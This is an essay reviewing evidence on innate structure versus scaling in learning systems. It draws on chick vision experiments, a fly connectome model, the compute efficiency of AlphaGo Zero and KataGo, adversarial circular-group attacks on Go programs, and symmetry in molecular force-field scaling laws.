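Newborn chicks group new objects by shape after seeing only one object, and Pandey and the Woods call such results the strongest evidence that shape perception is innate. In their 2025 experiment, they tested whether transformers would come to do the same. Their virtual object had two faces, each with its own colour and shape. The transformers grouped new objects by colour before training, but by shape after training on the chick's views.

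Whether a transformer learned to perceive shape depended on how many views of the object it got. When the researchers limited where the simulated chick could look or move, shape perception did not develop. A real chick collects these views just by walking around, which could explain how it learns about shape so quickly without any inherited knowledge of it.

The transformers, which the group calls "generic", had some human help. In a companion experiment, Pandey and colleagues trained them on video from cameras worn by adults, randomly changing the colours of 80% of the images and turning 20% grey. Training pulls altered versions of neighbouring images together, so it rewards a transformer for ignoring colour, which is a prior that engineers supplied. The group also tested a simulated human retina in place of the colour changes, and found that its uneven distribution of rods and cones also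 transforms images in a way that helps with learning shape. If so, an animal may inherit the useful prior in its eye rather than its brain.

*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports three experiments in which chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. In *Common Visual Learning Constraints in Transformers and Newborn Brains*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2024) used line drawings to compare chicks with transformers, and the group reports that both succeed and fail on the same visual tasks. Shared failures are better evidence of similar learning than shared successes, because there are many ways to get an easy task right.

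### Tasks on which chicks did better

The same laboratory has also found large advantages for chicks using a different kind of network. Garimella and colleagues put networks into virtual chicks that could walk, turn and move their heads. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward was the fraction of the virtual chick's view that the object filled. Training lasted 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each.

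All the virtual chicks with the simplest network learned to approach the object, much as real chicks do. But when both objects appeared on the familiar background, or both on new ones, they chose at random, because they had learned to approach the background. The researchers tried a variety of other networks, but none solved the task, while every real chick did.

*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) reports a similar gap in recognising an object from new angles. Its artificial agents also learned by reinforcement, from an internal reward, and they too imprinted. But they tended to recognise the object only from views similar to their training views, whereas almost all the chicks recognised it from new ones. The chicks also resembled one another much more than the agents did.

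The transformers and these agents both started from random weights, but the transformers handled new angles and the agents mostly did not, so random weights can't be the whole explanation. The training signal is one obvious possible cause. During Garimella and colleagues' training, the object and its background always appeared together, so an agent received the same reward for walking towards either, and nothing in the reward favoured telling them apart. Learning from successive images, by contrast, favours representing what stays the same as an object turns. This fits Marblestone's emphasis on training signals.

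The two sets of experiments differ in other ways, however. The agents had to choose their own movements, as a real chick does, while the transformers learned from images that a simulation had already collected with thorough head movements. Recognising an object from a new angle is also a different problem from separating it from a background that has always been there, so the transformers' success at the first doesn't mean they would manage the second.

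The group reported these advantages for chicks in 2023 and 2024. Its transformer papers of 2025 and 2026 report similarities between networks and newborn animals, and Justin Wood now defends the view that brains need no innate knowledge of objects. In an article for the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*, he compares brain development to protein folding. Genes specify a chain of amino acids, which settles into its shape by reaching a low-energy state. He proposes that a brain similarly settles into a structure that predicts its surroundings well. That would be another way for a small genome to produce a complicated brain, but the comparison doesn't show that brains develop like this.

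### What a chick knows before it sees anything

An experiment on object permanence, the expectation that hidden things continue to exist, looks more favourable to innate structure. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised eight chicks in a virtual room where nothing ever went behind anything else. In the tests, two screens rose from the floor, and either the chick's object moved behind one of them or a screen slid across to cover the object and then returned to its place with the object behind it. In the first minute after the object disappeared, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen when the object had moved, and seven of the eight did so when the screen had moved.

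The researchers then raised four other chicks in a world where an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other. The chicks saw this happen thousands of times, but they still searched where the object had disappeared, just like four chicks raised in a normal world. A strong prior like this gives the right answer before there is any data, but it also stops the animal from learning a rule that contradicts it. This does no harm in the real world, because objects don't jump between hiding places.

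Four chicks per group is a small sample, even with hundreds of trials for each bird. A simpler explanation might also be that a chick goes to where it last saw the object, without expecting anything. The sliding-screen trials make this less likely, because the object ended up away from where the chick had last seen it.

Chicks may learn even this prior before hatching, from retinal waves. Wood and colleagues note that each wave is a single connected patch that moves along a continuous path, much like an object. They suggest that the developing brain learns from the waves to expect objects to behave this way, and that the expectation becomes fixed after a critical period, when part of the brain becomes hard to change. Later experience can still damage it. Chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about develop impaired object permanence.

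Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, tested how much a network could learn from retinal waves alone. They used a simulator with settings for chicks, based on recordings of real retinas, and trained transformers on up to 160,000 images of waves. They looked for three features of a newborn visual system: early layers that respond to edges, later layers that respond to shapes, and layers that each take in a wider area of the image than the one before.

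To measure the response to edges, the researchers showed the transformers lines at ten angles and compared each layer's embeddings with an ideal pattern, in which similarity halves with every 10-degree difference in angle. Trained transformers developed all three features, which untrained ones lacked, and training on more images made the features stronger. The features didn't appear when the researchers put the images in random order, so the transformers must have been using the waves' smooth movement.

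Pandey and colleagues conclude that there is no need to give genes a central role in organising the visual system. They show that learning from waves is enough to produce these features, which is a good reply to the commenter who asked why evolution would leave the cortex to discover edges. They don't show that a chick's brain gets the features this way, and even if it does, genes still build the retina that produces the waves. Samantha Wood (2026) comes close to saying this in a talk abstract, where she attributes animals' abilities to general-purpose networks combined with specialised bodies.

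Some innate structure affects how fast chicks learn. Queen Mary University of London reports that Elisabetta Versace's work found chicks learned faster from some colours than others, notably red and blue, which are rare in natural scenes but common on hens. A bias like this takes very little information to inherit, and it directs learning to the things most worth learning about. Versace and the biologist Benjamin de Bivort have since modelled how an animal without experience could combine several such weak biases, and Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* says that using more than one cue reduces false alarms.

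The chick experiments partly support the argument against scaling. Chicks start with useful structure, but much of it may consist of eyes, movements, preferences and a few days of training data that they generate themselves. Engineers could supply all of these to a network that starts from random weights.

### Copying a circuit from a fly

Flies are better for studying inherited wiring because neuroscientists have mapped large parts of the fly's brain. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons connect to which, but leaves out other things a working model needs, such as how quickly each neuron responds.

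Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network whose connections follow the measured wiring of the fly's visual system. Neurons of the same type share the same missing values, so there were few to find. The researchers used deep learning methods to adjust these values until the network could detect motion, then compared the activity of its neurons with recordings from real flies.

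The activity of the network's units matched that of the fly's neurons, although the network had been trained only to detect motion. An ordinary network can solve a task in many ways, so there is no reason to expect a given unit to behave like a given fly neuron. Here the wiring evidently ruled out most of the other solutions. This is good evidence that an evolved circuit contains a great deal of information about how to perform its task, and that engineers can transfer this information to a machine without understanding it first. Transferring it this way also avoids Sutton's objection to built-in human knowledge.

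The result is less helpful on the question of efficiency. Matching a fly's neurons tests a theory about flies, and a network could pass that test while needing at least as many examples as an ordinary network to detect motion equally well. The researchers also had to train the copied circuit before it worked, because the wiring alone was incomplete. Motion detection is also a finished function, so there is no obvious reason a copy of it would help a machine learn anything else faster, as with Shuvaev and colleagues' compressed networks.

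Soon afterwards, Seung (2024) extended the approach to another circuit in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*. He analysed the fly's visual wiring and predicted that six cell types belong to a circuit for seeing form. From their connections alone, he worked out which part of the scene each type should respond to, and concluded that they signal the angle of lines and edges. These predictions need to be tested by experiment, but they suggest that a connectome can reveal what a circuit is for as well as how it might work.

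*The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses a model of the whole fly brain to estimate how activity in each neuron affects the others. In the model, small groups of neurons work largely independently, and stimulating one group has little effect outside it. If real fly brains work like this, engineers might be able to copy useful circuits one at a time. But other analyses of the same wiring find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread widely. According to the paper, experiments that disturb neurons and record the effects are still needed to determine how widely signals spread.

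Seung's circuit detects the angle of edges, and so do the early layers of a transformer trained on simulated retinal waves with a single graphics processor. Evolution may have taken a very long time to find edge detectors, but a network can now learn them with so little compute that copying them from a fly would save almost none. The circuits worth copying are those that training finds only with a great deal of compute, if at all. A chick's ability to separate an object from the only background it has ever seen may depend on such a circuit, but finding it would mean mapping and interpreting a much larger brain than a fly's.

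## Go programs: human knowledge, self-play and wasted compute

Go is only a few thousand years old, so evolution can't have given anyone a circuit for playing it. If people learn Go from less experience than a program needs, the reason must be something more general than an inherited skill at the game.

Go also provides a direct measurement of how much compute an early method wasted. Between 2015 and 2019, programs with different amounts of built-in human knowledge reached professional strength and beyond, and later programs matched earlier ones with far less compute. Current programs are stronger than these.

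In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### The self-play loop

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. In 2017, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random weights and learned without any human games.

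AlphaGo Zero's network takes in a position and puts out a probability for each move, along with a value, which is its estimate of who will win. Training repeats this loop:

1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which looks ahead along 1,600 possible lines of play. The search favours moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. The network evaluates each new position the search reaches.
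2. The program counts how often the search tried each move, turns the counts into probabilities, and uses these to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities closer to those from the search, and its values closer to the actual results.
5. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it takes over as the player that generates the next games.

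The loss for one position is

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the result (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's value, π is the search's probability for each move and p is the network's. Suppose the network gives a move only a 10% chance, but the search likes where it leads and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 simulations on it. The target for that move is then 75%, so next time the network will suggest it more readily. The next search starts from better suggestions and can improve on them again.

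The main run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. If a game averages 200 moves, that comes to about 1.6 trillion simulations, which used most of the compute. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat it by 100 games to 0.

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the result to the program no longer being held back by the limits of human knowledge. But AlphaGo Zero also differed from the other program in using a newer type of network and combining two networks into one. Each change was worth about 600 Elo points, and a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

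For a fairer comparison, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict moves in human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning method but started from human games and had hand-made features.

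Silver and colleagues report that learning without human games took only a few more hours than learning from them. That fits Sutton's history well, since human knowledge helped at the start and then stopped helping. It also means that ignoring human games wasted very little compute, so if self-play was inefficient, most of the waste must have been elsewhere.

### A program's games and a professional's

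Nihon Kiin's *History of Topics 2005* (2005) records the 1,200th win of Kobayashi Koichi, a leading Japanese professional. Counting practice games would make the total much higher. On a generous estimate, a professional who plays five games a day, every day, for 30 years plays about 55,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times as many.

AlphaGo Zero also became stronger than any professional, so this isn't a comparison at equal skill. Halfway through its run, it passed the version that beat Lee. If it played at a steady rate, it had played about 2.5 million games by then, or 45 professional careers' worth.

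However, professionals don't start from scratch. They have teachers and books, and Silver and colleagues describe the knowledge in those books as the product of millions of games over thousands of years. AlphaGo Zero had to rediscover that knowledge, including standard corner sequences that professionals memorise. It looks about 50 to 100 times less efficient than one player, but it may not look inefficient at all compared with the whole human tradition.

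But the order in which AlphaGo Zero learned things suggests that it learned differently from people. A ladder is a chase across the board in which one player keeps threatening to capture stones and the other keeps extending them to escape. Ladders are one of the first things a human beginner learns, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only late in training, well after it had learned much subtler ideas.

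### What the programmers had built in

Silver and colleagues described their program as starting "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. The psychologist Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected that it was no such thing. He writes cognition as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing things, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k and hardly any a. Before any self-play, AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it tree search, the rules of Go, the layout of the board, a convolutional network's local pattern detectors, and a procedure that exploited the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its merits.

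Silver and colleagues list most of these items themselves. Their list of domain knowledge leaves out tree search, which they treat as part of the learning method, but search raised the fully trained AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Without search, the program played the move its network rated highest, and it was rated slightly below the 2015 version of AlphaGo.

Marcus concludes that AlphaGo Zero shows "the power of building in the right stuff". He contrasts it with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which had no game rules or tree search built in, and infers that this extra structure partly explains AlphaGo Zero's superior performance at Go. He suspects that DeepMind tried the Atari system on Go and failed, but offers no evidence.

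The items on Marcus's list are very different. Tree search is a general method that Sutton recommends, while the rules of Go are what anyone would tell a human beginner. Marcus doubts that people are born with tree search, let alone the rules of Go, and notes that these programs in some ways depend more on particular built-in structure than people do. So the structure DeepMind supplied doesn't explain why people can learn Go from fewer games.

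Later programs show that some of this structure was optional. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes one such program, DeepMind's MuZero. AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess), used the real rules to work out the position that would follow each imagined move. MuZero instead turns the board into an internal list of numbers and learns to predict how that list changes after a move, along with the quantities it needs for planning. It then searches through these predictions.

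MuZero kept superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari games. This only partly answers Marcus, because the programmers still built in the tree search. But they no longer supplied the search with the game's rules, and one design could now handle both Go and Atari.

Marcus also said he would be astonished if a version without convolution, or something similar, could do as well with comparable training time. In July 2026, KataGo (2026), the project behind the strongest open-source Go program, released its first official version that supports transformers. It says these models are stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. This isn't a clean test of Marcus's claim, because the transformers had apparently learned from games generated by convolutional networks. The project only began switching its self-play to transformers in August. Still, the result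 suggests that convolution is less essential than it looked in 2018.

### How KataGo saved compute

David Wu started KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) kept the self-play loop, the random starting weights and the exclusion of human games, and tried to make the rest of the training process use less compute. He mainly compared KataGo with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero.

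ELF trained on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo surpassed it using about 27 processors of the same type for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years, roughly a fiftieth as much. Wu also estimated the amount of calculation each program's self-play needed, a comparison less affected by differences in engineering, and again found that KataGo needed about a fiftieth as much. With equal amounts of search, KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF.

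A comparison with AlphaZero itself would be less reliable, because AlphaZero ran on a different kind of chip, Google's TPU, and published totals for its Go training differ. Wu gives about 41 TPU-years, while *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) gives about 1.5 million TPU-hours, or about 171 TPU-years.

To find out where the savings came from, Wu removed one technique at a time and trained for about two days. He then measured how much longer the reduced program took than the full one to reach the same strength, which gives a speed-up factor for each technique.

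| Technique | What it does | Speed-up | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the search | Searches deeply on some turns and quickly on the rest | 1.37 | General |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the bad ones from the training target | 1.25 | General |
| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60 | General |
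| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 | General |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point, and by how much they will win | 1.65 | Go-specific |
| Go features | Supplies facts such as which stones a ladder would capture | 1.55 | Go-specific |

The general techniques together give a factor of about 3.6, and the Go-specific ones about 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to 9.1. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the measured saving therefore needed no knowledge of Go.

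Varying the search depth addresses a conflict in the original method. Each game has only one result, so the network needs many games to learn to judge positions, and quick searches produce more games. But deep searches produce better training data for choosing moves. At first, KataGo searched up to 600 positions on a quarter of its turns and up to 100 on the others, and trained only on the deeply searched turns. That averages at most 225 positions per move, compared with ELF's 1,600.

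Predicting who would own each point on the board saved the most compute. When a program loses because it misjudged one corner, AlphaGo Zero's training gives it only the result as feedback on its judgement, so the network needs many similar games to learn which part of the board was responsible. KataGo's training also gives an error for each point the network wrongly predicted it would own, and those errors are concentrated in the corner.

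Wu thinks the same trick could help elsewhere, whenever a result is made up of smaller events that a network can predict separately. If we therefore count it as a general method, the general share rises to a factor of 5.9 and the Go-specific share falls to 1.55. The trick is also good evidence for Marblestone's view that AI researchers have neglected training signals, because the same network learns more from the same games when it has more to predict.

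The six techniques leave a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspects that his short test runs underestimated several of them, because their effects were still growing when he stopped, and he attributes some of the rest to infrastructure and implementation. KataGo also started with a small network and moved to larger ones as it improved, which probably helped, though Wu didn't test this separately. By his formula, one evaluation by the smallest network takes about a 24th as much compute as one by the largest.

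KataGo reduced the amount of experience far less than it reduced compute. It played 4.2 million games, some of them on smaller boards, which is close to AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million, but its games took much less compute to produce. In self-play, a program generates its own data, so a shortage of data is a shortage of compute, and a 50-fold saving is very valuable. The gap in games between a program and a professional, however, stayed about the same size.

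KataGo supports the argument against scaling in its claim that early methods of learning from scratch wasted compute that a better method could save. It doesn't support blaming that waste on random initial weights, because KataGo started from them too. The saving came from several improvements, none of which increased efficiency by even a factor of two in Wu's tests, so KataGo isn't an example of one missing idea producing a large gain.

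The project later used its efficient training to produce stronger networks. By 2022 its networks had trained for over 15,000 processor-days, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), compared with 513 in Wu's original run.

Researchers are still finding ways to reduce the compute that Go programs need. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a method called KLENT and tests it on a 9 by 9 board. KLENT needed 800 million evaluations to reach a level of play that took AlphaZero 3.2 to 4 billion, four to five times as many. Small boards are much easier, so the reduction may not carry over to the full game.

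Another approach changes where games begin. AlphaZero starts every game from an empty board, so it must play through a long opening to reach a position worth studying. *Regret-Guided Search Control* describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that saves positions from previous games and searches, then starts new games from them. Go-Exploit learned from less experience than AlphaZero did on the 9 by 9 board. Human players also practise this way when they set up a difficult position and play from there.

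### Circular groups

The best Go programs are now much stronger than people in ordinary play. When Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played KataGo in 2026, the organisers gave him a two-stone handicap and extra time to make the match roughly even (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026). But the same kind of program can lose to a strategy that a human amateur would see through.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes how researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned to lure KataGo into forming a circular group of stones, and then to surround it. KataGo evaluates the group as safe until it is too late to save it. The adversary won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, although 64 is enough for superhuman play.

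People can learn the trick and use it to beat the programs. It also works on programs other than KataGo, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs. One, which KataGo's developers had introduced in December 2022, was to start a small fraction of self-play games from hand-written positions containing circular groups. This stopped the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries, one of which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. That adversary also used a circular group, but a larger and longer one.

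Tseng and colleagues next ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo resisted every adversary from earlier rounds. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much compute as KataGo, beat it in 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The new adversary again used a circular group. KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more positions, but it remained vulnerable.

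With their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network combines information from neighbouring points, so it might have trouble following a group all the way round a circle. They trained a program with a vision transformer instead, and it had the same weakness. *ResTNet* (2024) also proposes a transformer as a defence, on the grounds that judging these groups requires understanding the whole board. Given Tseng and colleagues' result, KataGo's recent move to transformers is not in itself a reason to expect the weakness to disappear.

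With convolution ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself never faces an opponent that exploits its mistakes about circular groups, because the copies make the same mistakes. It can learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in nearly all its games but fails badly on circular groups.

This explains how the mistake arises, but not why it is so hard to correct. The repaired programs saw many circular groups in training, and each time they learned to handle those particular shapes without learning the general idea. Human novices need only a short explanation, and can still apply it when the shape changes slightly. This is a clearer sign of poor data efficiency than the total number of games, because the programs had plenty of relevant examples and still generalised badly.

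The comparison isn't entirely fair to the programs. Nobody can play thousands of games against a human professional who never changes, to find their blind spots, so people may have weaknesses that we don't know about. We also can't tell from the comparison where the human advantage comes from. People see closed loops from infancy, in fences and bracelets, and can apply what they know to a ring of stones, whereas a program that has only played Go has to learn what a loop is from the game.

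## Vision and molecular models: built-in symmetry against more data

A symmetry is a change, such as turning a Go board by 90 degrees, that leaves the right answer unchanged or alters it predictably. Symmetries are a good test of innate structure because engineers can specify them exactly, build networks with and without them, and train both at several scales. They also test Sutton's advice, since symmetries are among the things he told researchers not to build in.

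### What the network no longer has to learn

A picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat if the cat moves to the left. But in a network that connects every unit to every pixel, each position has its own weights, so learning to detect an ear in one corner doesn't help the network detect one in another. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, a layer of 10,000 such units needs 100 million weights. In a convolutional layer, a detector covering 3 by 3 pixels uses the same nine weights at every position. Real layers use many detectors but still need far fewer weights than a fully connected layer.

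Molecular models have to deal with direction too. Chemists use them to predict the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. If someone turns a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces turn with it. A network whose output always turns with its input is rotationally equivariant. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, write the condition as

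f(g · x) = g · f(x)

where x is the input, f is the network and g is a rotation. In words, turning the molecule and then predicting the forces gives the same result as predicting the forces and then turning them. Suppose two atoms on an east–west line attract each other. After a quarter turn they lie on a north–south line, and the forces should point north and south with the same strength as before. An equivariant network that gets the original case right gets the turned one right automatically, whereas a plain network has to learn it separately.

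One such network is NequIP, which Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues (2021) introduced in *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials*. It describes each atom with vectors as well as ordinary numbers. To pass information between neighbouring atoms, the network multiplies a function of their distance by a function of their direction. Of the two, training adjusts only the distance function. The direction function uses spherical harmonics, a standard mathematical family, to guarantee that the vectors rotate with the molecule.

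Engineers can also leave a symmetry out of the model and train it on transformed copies of each example, which is called data augmentation. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate how many copies of one atomic structure a model would need to learn each symmetry.

| Symmetry | Copies needed |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
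| Rotation | about 20,000 |
| Shift in position | about a million for a small repeating crystal cell, otherwise unlimited |
| Renumbering 30 neighbouring atoms | 30!, or about 2.7 × 10³² |

The figure for rotation comes from dividing a sphere with a radius of 4 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) into patches 0.1 ångströms across, roughly the scale on which the energy changes noticeably. A large dataset already contains some of these rotated copies, because it includes similar groups of atoms facing different ways. Nobody can train on 30! copies, so nearly all current models build in symmetry under renumbering and shifts. The dispute is about whether to build in rotation too, and even the "unconstrained" models in it have a good deal of built-in structure.

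### The constant and the exponent

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how error falls as resources grow. For compute, its usual form is

error = E + A × C^(−a)

where C is compute and E is the error that remains however much compute a company spends. The constant A sets the overall level of the rest, and the exponent a sets how quickly it falls. Built-in structure can help by lowering A or by raising a, and these have very different consequences.

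An invented learner has E = 0, A = 1 and a = 0.25. Sixteen times as much compute halves its error, since 16^0.25 is 2. One improved version has A = 0.5, and another has a = 0.30. The table gives the compute, in arbitrary units, that each needs to match the original.

| Original learner's compute | Error | Compute with A halved | Saving | Compute with a = 0.30 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.03 | 6.25 × 10⁴ | 16-fold | 10⁵ | 10-fold |
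| 10¹² | 0.001 | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 16-fold | 10¹⁰ | 100-fold |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.00003 | 6.25 × 10¹⁶ | 16-fold | 10¹⁵ | 1,000-fold |

Halving the constant saves the same factor at every scale, while raising the exponent saves more as compute grows, even though it looks like the worse improvement at the smallest scale.

The size of a compute overhang therefore depends on whether a better method lowers the constant A or raises the exponent a. Neither change removes E. If the method lowers A, the jump is a fixed factor, and researchers can measure all of it in a small experiment. If it raises a, the jump grows with every chip that companies have already bought, and small experiments understate it. A method with a higher exponent but a worse constant could even lose to current methods at every scale a university can afford, so a large overhang could go unnoticed. However, forecasts based on exponents are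 fragile, because a small error in the fitted exponent becomes a large error in the estimated saving over several orders of magnitude.

The formula also works with the amount of data in place of C. In that form, a method that raises the exponent creates a data overhang that grows with the amount people have collected.

### Photographs

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers, training both on labelled image collections of different sizes. The convolutional networks were more accurate when trained on 1.3 million images, but the transformers overtook them at 14 million and 303 million.

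The researchers also trained both kinds of network on random subsets of the largest collection to locate the crossover more precisely. A transformer that ran slightly faster than a standard convolutional network did much worse with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more. On the full collection, transformers matched the accuracy of convolutional networks with a quarter to half of the compute.

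Convolution therefore reduced the amount of data needed when data were scarce but wasted compute when they were plentiful, which is the pattern Sutton describes. In the formula for data, it behaved like a prior that lowers A but also lowers a, although Dosovitskiy and colleagues didn't fit exponents.

The transformers seem to have learned part of what convolution supplies. After training, some of their early layers combined information mainly from nearby patches, and the numbers that marked each patch's position reflected the rows and columns of the image. Adding a convolutional network before the transformer helped slightly at small compute budgets, but not for larger models. This surprised the researchers, who had expected local processing to help at any size.

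These results don't contradict the chick experiments, because sorting photographs into a thousand categories is much harder than recognising a few simple objects.

### Forces on atoms

Training data for molecular models are hard to produce because each example normally comes from a quantum-mechanical calculation. A prior that reduces the number of examples a model needs is therefore more valuable for molecules than for photographs.

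Batzner and colleagues trained NequIP on 133 structures of liquid water and ice. They compared it with DeepMD, an earlier model without equivariant features that had trained on 133,500 structures from the same data. NequIP's force errors were less than half of DeepMD's on all four kinds of sample. On liquid water, they were 12 units, compared with 40 for DeepMD. DeepMD predicted energies more accurately. Batzner and colleagues point out that a structure of N atoms provides 3N force values but only one energy, so 133 structures provide many more than 133 force values for training.

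Because NequIP and DeepMD differ in many ways, the thousandfold saving may not all come from symmetry. Batzner and colleagues therefore also tested NequIP with its arrows switched off, so that it used only distances. This version still gave the same energy however a molecule was turned, but lost much of the information about direction. With 1,000 examples of aspirin, its force error was 41.9 units, compared with 12.9 for the version with simple arrows and 8.5 for the most detailed one.

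*E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* then varied the amount of data from 10 to 1,000 water structures. The networks with arrows did better throughout, and their error also fell faster as data increased. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had found that changing the method usually changes the constant but not the exponent. The difference remained when they matched the networks' numbers of weights. These results are evidence about the exponent for data, but they provide little evidence about compute.

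### Two answers about compute

Brehmer and colleagues measured compute directly. Their task was to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide, using cheap data from a physics simulator. They compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design, on budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. With E set to zero, the fitted laws were

plain: error = 1.03 × C^(−0.268)

equivariant: error = 0.14 × C^(−0.236)

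The margins of error on the two exponents overlap, so the researchers found no real difference between them. The equivariant transformer's advantage was in the constant, which made its error about half the plain transformer's throughout. Halving the error takes much more compute when exponents are this small. By these formulas, the equivariant transformer could match the plain one's 10¹⁹ FLOP result with about a twelfth of that compute.

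The twelvefold advantage may overstate the practical benefit, because Brehmer and colleagues counted idealised operations, and graphics processors run some equivariant operations slowly. Two of their models with the same nominal FLOP could differ in training time by as much as a factor of ten, which would cancel most of the advantage.

The equivariant transformer also did better with few examples, but data augmentation closed this gap when the plain transformer was trained for thousands of passes over its data. The compute budget was the same in both cases, so here augmentation improved data efficiency without extra compute.

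Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a different conclusion. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecules and fitted a compute scaling law to each, again with E close to zero. The last column of the table is calculated from the exponents.

| Network | How it handles direction | Exponent | Extra compute to halve the error |
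|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 130-fold |
| EGNN | Simple arrows | 0.173 | 55-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Distances, and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 15-fold |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric objects | 0.403 | 6-fold |

If these exponents hold at larger scales, leaving out built-in symmetry becomes more wasteful as scale increases. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ordering when they measured training time on identical hardware, so the equivariant models keep their advantage even though their operations are slower.

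They also tested substitutes for built-in symmetry. Penalising the plain network whenever its predictions did not rotate with the molecule multiplied training compute by six and left the compute exponent unchanged. They then trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. The plain network began to overfit without augmentation and returned to its earlier exponent of about 0.14 with it, while eSEN's lead kept growing. Averaging the plain network's predictions over several rotations improved the constant but not the exponent.

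Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that engineers should not leave a network to discover symmetry, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of symmetry well. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all have rotational symmetry built in, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403, so symmetry alone can't explain the differences among them. Most of the improvement seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry, and eSEN's exponent rose when the researchers let it use more detailed geometric objects. Going from no rotational symmetry to EGNN raises the exponent much less.

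Theory also predicts that built-in symmetry raises the relevant exponent, but by much less. In *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, Zhao and Ren (2026) calculate that removing shifts and rotations takes six dimensions away from the problem. If d numbers describe the molecule, the exponent should rise by a fraction 6/(d − 6). Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's molecules average about 27 atoms, with three coordinates each, so d is about 81 and the rise should be about 8%. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured nearly a threefold rise between the plain network and eSEN, and they remark that a reduction in dimensions can't explain so large a change.

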